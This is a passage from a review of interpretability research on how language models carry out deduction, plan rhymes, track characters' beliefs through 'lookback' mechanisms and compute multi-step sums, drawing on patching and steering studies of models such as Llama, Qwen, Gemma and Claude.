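In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) had five models write out deductions from sets of 8 to 18 rules and facts. The models were least certain when they had to choose a fact, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule. The researchers patched attention heads at the position just before each of these decisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching 30 of the 1,024 heads restored nearly all of the preference for the right fact or rule. Patching the same proportion of heads in each model restored about 60%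 to 85% of the preference for the right decision about adding a fact.

The heads that read the rules and facts were in earlier layers, and most groups of them had much less effect. The researchers suspect that many of these heads carry the same information and can replace one another.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed about 3% of each model's heads, chosen from those important for reading or for any of the three decisions. The models then got almost no steps right, while removing random heads from the same layers did much less harm. The models could still produce the format of a proof without its logic. Their general knowledge also suffered, though less, so these heads do more than deduction. Some of the damage may be an artefact of setting the heads' outputs to zero.

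Attention can carry out much of a deduction by finding and copying tokens. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained a two-layer network without MLPs to decide whether one letter implies another, given five shuffled implications. The network wrote out the chain of implications step by step, relying largely on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. From B, an induction head can find "B → C" and supply C. Networks trained to answer without writing out the chain failed unless they could exploit biases in the data.

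Different kinds of logical inference may depend on different circuits. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on one pattern of inference at a time and measured the effect on others. Accuracy changed more on patterns whose circuits were closer to that of the trained pattern. A finding about one kind of inference may therefore not hold for another, even within logic.

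### Deduction beside addition

When a model adds two numbers, attention heads deliver the numbers and MLPs produce the sum. In the circuit for the question about M, heads do most of the computation, and most MLPs transmit little of the effect of changing the question. Part of this difference probably arises because the answer K is already in the prompt, where heads can copy it, while 95 does not appear in 36 + 59.

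The problems in PropLogic-MI are more like sums, because the model has to compute a truth value that the facts do not state. Overwriting the MLPs' outputs did affect the answers there, although Chen and colleagues could not tell what the MLPs were computing. The division between heads and MLPs may therefore depend more on whether a model can copy the answer than on whether the task is logical or arithmetical. The neuron overlaps that Han and colleagues reported don't show whether this is the case.

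The two tasks also differ in where in the prompt the computation happens. Llama 3 8B can add three numbers almost entirely at the last position. The circuit for M first identifies the rule at the question's letter and then, at the end of the prompt, uses the facts.

There is little sign that the numerical features carry over to deduction. A model can represent 36 by its size and its angles on several circles because sums depend on how numbers relate to one another. Deduction about K and M doesn't depend on their order in the alphabet, so the circuit has to carry something more like a pointer that determines which rule or fact later attention heads read.

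It is also harder to argue that the models follow one general procedure for logic. The four groups of heads form a sensible sequence, but the evidence for them comes from a single template with two rules. Qwen3-14B got every problem based on De Morgan's law right, but only 54% of those based on the law that "A and not A" is always false. A general method for evaluating expressions should not struggle with the second law, which is simpler. Models may have a similar weakness when they do multi-step arithmetic without writing out the steps. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which models did well on maths problems with a fixed pattern but failed to generalise when the pattern varied. The researchers attributed this mainly to shortcuts.

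The most obvious resemblance between deduction and addition is that both proceed in stages across layers, but this is weak evidence that models reason the same way in both. When two prompts differ in one token, the difference has to travel from that token to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Patching will therefore tend to find effects at the changed token in early layers and at the last position in later layers, whatever the transformer's task. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), another survey, reports that when a question requires combining two facts, early layers identify the intermediate fact and later layers use it, and that models carry out the parts of a composite instruction at different depths.

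Matching names and copying what goes with them is almost as common. GPT-2 does this to predict who receives a gift, and the small network in *Assign and Add* does it to find a variable's value.

Choosing one piece of text based on another is more characteristic of deduction. The question determines which rule matters, the rule determines which facts matter, and the word "and" or "or" determines how to combine them. A bare sum such as 36 + 59 requires none of this, because the numbers are always in the same places. In a word problem, the model has to select the relevant numbers based on the surrounding text, so the attention heads that do this are a better place to look for a mechanism shared with deduction than the neurons that add the numbers.

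## How language models plan ahead

When a model adds two numbers or classifies a statement as true or false, it can use the result at once, but a plan has to last longer. If a model selects the last word of a line before writing the line, its activations have to preserve that choice over several forward passes and influence the words in between. Researchers have looked for such plans mostly in rhyming couplets, and they disagree about how many models form them.

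### Two tests for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two effects of a model's internal representation of a word. The representation must make the model write that word later, with at least one other token in between (forward planning), and must also make it write a context that the word fits (backward planning). A model meets both conditions if, in the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", it writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant". The definition covers plans that the model never writes down, unlike those in written reasoning.

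To test for forward planning, researchers alter the suspected representation of a later word early on and check whether that word changes. To test for backward planning, they check whether the words leading up to it also change to suit the new ending.

Being able to read a future word from the activations satisfies neither condition. Anyone can predict how a model will continue 0, 2, 4, 6, but the model needs no plan to continue the sequence. In a less obvious example from Hanna and Ameisen, models had to continue a children's story by introducing an animal. A classifier could predict fairly well which of four animals would appear from Llama 3 8B's activations at the end of the prompt. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model wrote that animal less than 10% of the time. In Darade and Thorat's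 digit network, a quotient was likewise readable but unused.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning comes from the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced 36 + 59. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, combining features for sound and meaning only when it reached the last word.

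The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the predicted last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote a transition that led to "habit" instead.

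In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. In one poem, the second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The whole line changed to suit its new ending, so these interventions are good evidence that Claude plans both forward and backward. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed them in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan.

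### Couplets in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme by adding a vector to the residual stream at a single token, a technique called steering:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{new}}$ is the average activation at that token over 85 first lines with the new rhyme, and $\bar{h}_{\text{old}}$ is the average over 85 with the old rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the second line then had the new rhyme about as often as it had the correct rhyme without steering.

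This alone is weak evidence of a plan. If the vector makes "wing" resemble "light", a model could write most of the second line without a plan, then use the altered word to choose a rhyme. The case for planning depends on the words in between. To test them, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. For example, steering one couplet towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" suggest "light" even to a reader who has not seen the first line. In all 23 models, the new last word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, and Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

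Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest completed about 60% of 985 couplets with a correct rhyme. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

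For the backward test, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and asked the model to complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered line had not prepared for it any better than the original. The circuits suggest this is because, near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending cause attention heads to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. The larger models occasionally prepared a short phrase such as "in the night", but seldom a whole line.

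In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) focused on the line break, the position that mattered in Claude. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear classifier predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at the next token. They then replaced the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme 67% of the time, but no other model did so more than 7% of the time. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line instead caused the switch 42% to 90% of the time in all the models with at least 3 billion parameters.

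In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme's influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30, largely through five attention heads. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, but patching the outputs of all five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the entire residual stream at the best layer.

The evidence for planning is weakest in the smallest models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adapted the Claude experiment to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the features for the poem's rhyme and adding one for "around" at the line break made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases. The intervention was strong enough to change the next word, but it did not change the plan for the line or redirect the rhyme. One resulting line was "Around the town, she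 went about."

The intervention also slightly increased the number of lines that ended in the new rhyme, from 21 to 38, but many of these lines simply repeated "around". When Jacopin left out lines in which the word had already appeared, the count was 20 without the intervention and 4 with it.

These experiments depended on choosing the right features, so Jacopin also tried a method that doesn't use features. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth, and copied all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break from one poem to the other. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could detect a rate of 1.4%. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not use the line break to plan its rhymes, but the test covered only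 this one small model.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Evidence required | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line suggests its rhyme without the first line | All 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Steering changes the rhyme, and the new line suits the new rhyme better | The larger Qwen3 models meet the first condition, and none clearly meets the second |
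| Ma and Rui | Replacing activations at the line break changes the rhyme | One of 14 models |
| Jacopin | Intervening at the line break changes the rhyme | None of the small models tested |

The studies' results are much closer when they measure the same thing. Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break, which had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and in Gemma 3 27B, the model that Ma and Rui singled out. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a rhyme counts as planned if the model keeps reading it from the word that established the rhyme.

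Evidence for backward planning also depends on the standard used. Maar and colleagues required only that a line suggest its rhyme more often than chance, which could happen without a plan. For example, a first line about darkness that ends in "night" makes a second line about darkness more likely, and that line may well end in "light". Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but the steering vector may carry some of the rhyming words' meaning as well as their sound. Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard by comparing how well two lines set up the same rhyme.

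The same difference appears in a simpler task, choosing between "a" and "an", where a small model can be influenced by the coming noun but fail to use it reliably. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards an answer that needed the other article, the proportions of "a" and "an" shifted in the right direction in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models chose the right article without steering. The two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

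Both studies found that planning generally increases with model size, and Maar and colleagues also found more planning in models trained to follow instructions. The strongest current models may therefore plan considerably more than any of these open models. For rhymes, studies have so far found evidence of forward influence in many models, but evidence of whole-line planning in only a few.

### Moving boxes in Sokoban

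A poem has no correct plan to compare with the model's. The puzzle game Sokoban is closer to arithmetic in this respect, because a computer can check a plan by playing it out. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network that had learned the game through trial and error. The network is recurrent, meaning it passes information through the same layers repeatedly, and it keeps some activations from one move to the next. Some of these activations form maps of the board, which the researchers call path channels. Each map mainly represents one direction, and a high value on a square means a box there will later move that way.

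The network builds its plan from both ends, first marking likely moves next to the boxes and targets. At each step, fixed patterns of weights extend these marks to neighbouring squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes remain, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression in one puzzle, both routes stayed active.

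To test whether the maps hold the plan, researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, which lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. By changing the values in the box maps, the researchers could make the network take a different move that they had chosen about 86% of the time.

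Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network could keep longer paths stable and solve a 40-by-40 puzzle. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks of the same design.

The small transformer that finds paths in trees also works backwards from its goal, so the two networks share part of a procedure despite their different designs. No comparable account exists for language models. The poetry studies show that a representation of the last word can influence earlier words, but they don't show that a model searches through possible sequences of steps.

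### Plans beside sums

Rhyme planning somewhat resembles the parallel paths that Claude uses for addition. Qwen3 models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Many words match one of these features, but far fewer match both, much as an approximate size and a last digit together determine a sum. Candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit", or two routes in Sokoban, are parallel in a different way. Each is a complete alternative and only one can be used, whereas the two paths in addition each supply part of the answer.

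The Claude couplet also involves something like a lookup table. A feature for a sound activates features for words with that sound, so the model presumably relies on stored associations. But the lookup features for addition combine two inputs, such as a 6 and a 9, while this step goes from one sound to several candidate words. These resemblances are between descriptions, and no experiment has tested whether the computations have more in common.

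Attention heads and MLPs also play similar roles in rhyming and addition. In four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed in Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. They carried rhyme information from the first line to the second, where MLPs converted it into predictions for particular words. As with deduction, this resemblance to addition is weak evidence of a shared procedure. The heads attended to the first line throughout the second line but affected the output mainly near its end, a delay that a short sum does not require.

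No study seems to have measured how much the circuits for planning and arithmetic overlap in one model. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a sum and how it writes a couplet, but as separate case studies. Han and colleagues did not include planning tasks in their comparison.

Hanna and Ameisen came closest to testing arithmetic and planning together, with a task in which models had to subtract before choosing a verb. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is" because the answer is 1. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was right, while the two smallest mostly failed. The small models could do the subtraction, though. Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb, and the small ones did so even after the wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

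A model that can calculate an answer therefore cannot always plan with it. Some of the weaker models had features for the answer active before the verb, and boosting planning features to five times their usual strength made the correct verb more likely. But Hanna and Ameisen did not compare these circuits with the one for a plain subtraction. A direct test, like the one Feucht and colleagues ran on month questions, would be to patch the result of "5 − 4 =" into a sentence that needs "are" and see whether the verb changes to "is".

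The evidence on whether planning has its own components is also thin. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) compared rhyming with factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B. Five attention heads responded strongly in at least two of four rhyming prompts, and none of them was among the ten most important heads for recalling facts. But the model has 512 heads, so random sets of five and ten would share none about 90% of the time. The most important head for facts was also the most important for one of the rhymes. According to a correction from July 2026, what Jacopin had called the planning site was the last token of the prompt, so the heads may help write a rhyme that is due immediately rather than plan one in advance.

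Maar and colleagues offer a somewhat better comparison, between two planning tasks. The attention heads that carried rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question, where a different head seemed important. Hanna and Ameisen likewise suspect that models learn to plan separately for each task. The successful circuits still often follow the same pattern, in which features for a planned word activate other features that adjust the words before it. If models do learn planning separately for each task, a finding about one planning task may not carry over fully to another, and findings may carry over even less between planning and arithmetic.

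### A convenient kind of plan

Couplets have become popular test cases for many of the same reasons as sums. Researchers can generate hundreds of first lines, they know where the rhyme should come, and they can check most of the answers with a pronouncing dictionary. Changing the last word of a first line from "fright" to "fear" gives a minimal pair whose two lines call for different rhymes.

The evidence from rhyming couplets is similarly selective. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits only for couplets that the model had rhymed correctly. Gemma 2 2B produced no rhymes when given only a single line, but succeeded 78% of the time when the prompt included a rhyming example. Jacopin also tried to study navigation on a grid, but the small models were too poor at it to be tested for planning.

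Nearly all the detailed evidence about planning in language models therefore concerns a word that the model will write a few words later. The planned word constrains the text in between, but planning it doesn't involve actions that must happen in a certain order. A model can prepare for "rabbit" without being able to work out that it must fetch the key from the kitchen before opening the chest in the attic.

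## How language models track what people believe

To answer a question about what someone believes, a model has to distinguish the facts from that person's beliefs, such as where Anna's keys are from where she thinks they are. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models answer such questions about a set of very simple stories called CausalToM. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel.

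### Two characters and two drinks

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. According to the prompt, characters know only what they do or can observe, and the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The model should therefore answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

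Llama-3-70B gives every character, object and drink an order tag, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. The model then copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which also holds the drink's own tag. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their tags to the end of the prompt. Attention heads there match these tags to the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieve the drink's own tag, "second drink". Later heads use that tag to locate the coffee and retrieve the word itself.

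Prakash and colleagues call each of these two retrievals a lookback. In a lookback, the model copies one reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside stored information, and the other, the pointer, sits where the model will use that information. Attention connects the two copies because they match. This suits a model that processes text from left to right, since it can label the contents of a story before the question appears.

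The researchers located each step by patching activations between pairs of stories. Each experiment used 80 pairs, drawn only from stories that the model answered correctly. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers.

| What the activations carry | Position | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order tags of characters and objects | Their own tokens in the story | 20 to 34 |
| Those tags, together with the drink's tag | The drink's token | 33 to 38 |
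| The tag of the right drink | End of the prompt | 34 to 52 |
| The word for the drink | End of the prompt | From 56 |

The best evidence for the tags comes from a pair of stories that Prakash and colleagues use as an illustration. The original is the story above, where the answer is "coffee". In the other, Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains, so the second answer is "tea".

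The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the first. From layer 56 on, this changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the model had already retrieved the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. At these earlier layers, the activation must have represented something like "the first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first, rather than the word "tea".

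Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results, although the researchers patched only whole activations in these models and did not look for the directions that hold the tags. All three models got more than 80% of the questions right. Most smaller models did much worse, so their failures may have a different explanation.

Order tags also work less well when there are more items to track. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". With 20 items, the order tag determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There, models relied more on matching words and on direct pointers to the answer. A theory based on examples with two drinks therefore explains only part of how models retrieve information from longer texts.

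### Who can see whom

In some of the stories, Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. This means Bob knows about the coffee, so the model has to connect him with an event he took no part in. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model does this with a third lookback. The sentence about who can see whom gets its own tag, and later tokens use a copy of that tag to retrieve information about the observed character.

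To test this, they patched activations from a story in which the character could see into one in which the character couldn't. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and everything after it changed the answer from about layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. The researchers attribute this to each patch replacing only one of the two matching copies.

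This is weaker evidence than the switch to "beer", because the same gap would appear if several heads in those layers each moved part of the information directly, without a pointer. Prakash and colleagues also couldn't establish exactly what the third lookback retrieves, though their results suggest it is the observed character's order tag. When they added a third character, object and drink, none of the three models could reliably answer questions that depended on who saw whom.

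### False beliefs

No character in CausalToM holds a false belief. Nobody replaces a drink, so the right answer is always either the true contents or "unknown". In the stories without visibility sentences, a model could answer every question correctly by checking whether the character and the container appear in the same sentence.

Prakash and colleagues therefore also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an existing dataset that includes false beliefs. In one experiment, the right answer to the first story was "almond milk", the second of two options, and the right answer to an unrelated second story was "thrilling plot", the first of two. When they copied the activation at the end of the second story's prompt into the first story's prompt, the model answered the first story with "oat milk", its first option. This worked at layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before, and the answer itself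 appeared after layer 59.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories are too irregular for most of their experiments. They also found that the model stores the pointer along quite different directions in the two datasets. So even between two sets of belief questions, the procedure carries over but the exact representation does not. Someone looking only for shared directions would have missed the similarity.

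### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A model could also pass such tests by tracking what a text says about objects, without representing minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this by comparing beliefs with other things that can go out of date. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. A third version uses Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, whereas after `b = a`, `b` changes too.

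In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of attention heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35, detects whether the belief, photograph or variable is out of date. Another group, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. The researchers patched every head and compared the pattern of effects across tasks. For the first group, the pattern for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for code.

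They then pushed the outputs of 22 of these heads in the direction that separates outdated from current cases. A direction measured on photographs changed the answers to belief questions slightly more than one measured on beliefs, and a direction measured on code had 75% as much effect. Transfer the other way was weaker. On code, the belief direction had only 36% as much effect as the one measured on code.

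Neuroscientists have found that a region of the human brain called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Sahin and colleagues found no comparable specialisation in the model, though they don't rule it out.

Their experiment also could not have detected an earlier step, because they patched heads only at the end of the prompt. By then, the model may already have inferred from "unable to see the truck" that Alice did not see it move. That inference could require a mechanism specific to reasoning about people, even if the model then processes an outdated belief and an outdated photograph the same way. In CausalToM, information about who can see whom has an effect much earlier in the prompt.

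In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) come closer to isolating that step. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, they fitted a few directions in the activations to control the answer about Anna's belief. The same directions controlled the answer about reality almost as well. The models therefore seem to store both colours in the same format and choose between them when they reach the question.

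Other directions, at the last token of the question, control whether the model answers with the real colour or the colour Anna believes the object to be. Copying the activation along these directions from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object made the model switch from the real colour to the one Anna believes. It never produced the colour from the other sentence. Like the order tag that produced "beer", the copied activation determines which information the model uses from the story but doesn't contain the answer itself.

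Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer from what someone saw. In the stories that require inference, two characters paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of the painters. Changing which painter the observer sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer 99% of the time. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about visibility made no difference in that model. Models with 3 billion parameters could not reliably infer such beliefs from what the observer saw. The researchers propose that both kinds of belief end up in the same store, but that only an inferred belief needs a lookback to get there. They have not located the components that make the inference.

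Choosing between versions of the facts does not seem specific to beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that directions fitted to one kind of context, such as a belief, a film, the past or a hypothetical case, also work on the others. However, the beliefs in their texts are all stated outright, and their models have only about 3 billion parameters, the size at which models failed to infer beliefs from what someone could see.

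Some studies do report components specific to beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models, some of which matter when a model reports another person's belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) finds heads that distinguish true from false beliefs in models that also process images. These heads could instead be detecting that something is out of date, as Sahin and colleagues describe. To show that a head is specific to beliefs, researchers would have to test it on a matched task without people, such as the photograph task.

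*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identifies a very small set of parameters that theory-of-mind performance depends on, and links them to how models encode word position. Changing these parameters also impairs general language understanding.

The evidence suggests that these models answer simple belief questions mostly with general machinery for storing and retrieving information. That machinery may still represent beliefs in a useful sense, since the model has to keep what Alice believes separate from what is true. But these tests use short stories with two possible answers. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got only 9% right on stories generated to be difficult.

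### Beside sums and deductions

MLPs compute the answer to a sum at the end of the prompt. For the belief question about drinks, the answer is already in the story, and the end of the prompt holds only a reference to it for almost 20 layers.

When Feucht and colleagues used patching to copy the total from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model often answered 14, because 14 means the same in any prompt. The meaning of a tag for "the first drink", however, depends on the story, so it can refer to beer in one and tea in another. As with deduction, the Fourier features that help a model add would be no use for tracking beliefs.

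Deduction resembles belief tracking much more closely than arithmetic does. To decide whether a statement is true, the models that Hong and colleagues studied first find a rule and then the fact that the rule requires. Answering a question about someone's belief also takes two searches, with the result of one guiding the other. In both tasks, attention does most of the selecting, and the answer appears late in the computation.

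Belief tracking and deduction may still differ in what the attention heads match. If the keys had held only order tags, Hong and colleagues' test with reversed rules would have shown little effect, because the first rule has the same tag in either order. The heads that locate the rule therefore probably match the letter M itself. Researchers could test whether order tags play any part in deduction by repeating the "beer" experiment with two rules instead of two drinks.

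Reasoning with a fact also takes more than retrieving it. Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that assigns an object to a person according to its colour. The directions that controlled which person the model named were separate from those that controlled which colour it reported. Even a complete account of lookbacks might therefore leave out how a model draws a conclusion from what it has retrieved.

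### Numbers that a model has to look up

A plain sum gives a lookback little to do, but lookups become useful when a problem refers to its numbers indirectly.

The small network that Exoo and colleagues trained on problems such as b = 17, b + 19 = ? has both halves of a lookback, with one copy of the name b at the number 17 and another at the equals sign. It matches these copies, which come from separate mentions of b, instead of matching order tags. Exoo and colleagues describe this as a modified induction head. But according to Prakash and colleagues, an ordinary induction head moves information only to the next token, whereas a lookback also copies it to the place where it is used. By that criterion, the network's mechanism is closer to a lookback. The network learned to add before it learned to look up variables, which is further evidence that the two skills are separate.

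*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a similar lookup in a task that involves numbers but no calculation. A transformer reads a short program and outputs the number assigned to one of the program's variables. During training, it first guessed at random, then favoured early assignments, and finally learned a systematic lookup.

Networks can do some arithmetic almost entirely by looking things up. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on groups, a kind of structure that includes modular addition, but changed the meaning of every symbol from one sequence to the next. A symbol with no fixed meaning can't have a fixed angle on a circle, and the networks did not learn the Fourier method. One attention head did most of the copying, by finding the same problem earlier in the sequence, sometimes with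 its two symbols reversed. The networks also learned to recognise the symbol that acts like zero and to rule out impossible answers. Whether a network calculates or looks things up therefore depends less on whether the task is mathematical than on whether its symbols have a stable meaning. Numbers usually have a stable meaning, but "the cup" refers to something different in every story.

Word problems fall in between. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined Llama-3.3-70B just before it gave its answer. The model had selected which operations to use by layer 36, and the numbers became readable at layer 40. This order resembles the belief stories, where a reference to the drink arrives before the word, but heads could also be copying the numbers without a pointer. A stricter test would use two problems, one that needs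 its first quantity and one that needs its second. If copying an early activation from one problem into the other made the model calculate with the wrong number from the problem it was solving, that would be good evidence of a lookback.

### Feelings, norms and motives

All of this concerns who knows what, which is one part of social reasoning. Sahin and colleagues note that their results don't cover intentions, desires or beliefs about other people's beliefs. Steele and colleagues have an early result from single models, in which a belief about a belief uses the same store of values but a separate set of directions to select from it.

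For emotions and social norms, Han and colleagues' comparison shows which neurons matter and how much their circuits overlap, but not what the neurons compute. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) infers that understanding emotions is a basis for taking another person's perspective, but its evidence is suggestive at most. Steering a model raised its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM questions from 32.5% to 46.7%, and classifiers detected more emotional and less analytical processing, but steering could have caused both changes independently.

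Lookbacks alone may not explain such cases. A model can retrieve "drawer" from the story about Anna because the word is there, but a story about Ali losing a competition need not contain the word "sad", so the model may have to produce it from what it has learned about people. In that respect, a question about Ali's feelings is more like a sum than like a question about where Anna will look for her keys.

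## Reasoning written out over many steps

Nearly all the circuits described so far produce one token in one forward pass, but current models usually write out their reasoning, often at great length, before they answer. A word problem in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) illustrates the difference. Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more from a friend and uses 13 on a card. How many does she have left?

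Suppose a model has to calculate 30 + 30 − 13. If it must answer immediately, anything it does with the subtotal of 60 happens in its activations, and researchers have to look for it there. If it first writes "30 + 30 = 60", later forward passes can read the subtotal from the text, and the model only has to calculate 60 − 13. Researchers have studied this kind of calculation in detail. Their accounts may explain how the model arrives at 60 and 47, but not why it added before subtracting or why it stopped at 47, and a long solution contains hundreds of such choices.

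The best-known trace is of a model adding 36 and 59, but in 2026 models were writing research-level mathematical proofs. No published circuit comes close to explaining how a model finds such a proof.

### Looking for the subtotal

Small models used to be poor at solving multi-step sums without writing out the steps. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly do it, while Qwen2.5-72B got more than half of the five-step sums right.

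Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied when nine models work out the values in problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. They trained classifiers to read A and B from the activations at each token. Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote its steps, the best classifiers got B right 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. While it wrote them, accuracy rose to 100% for B and 97.4% for A. Patching the written steps changed the final answer, whereas patching the question had little effect. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute each value as they write, and that the written steps therefore reflect the real computation.

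The classifiers are the weaker part of this evidence. Merin found that even a digit copied straight from the question is hard to read at the end of the prompt. A classifier trained on 45,000 questions and given one prompt at a time recovered such a digit from Qwen2.5-7B at most 52% of the time. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit recovered it 86% of the time, so the classifier was missing information that was present. A successful classifier can also mislead, because the end of the prompt holds traces of all the inputs. A classifier for B = 5 may be detecting the inputs 2 and 3 instead of the computed 5.

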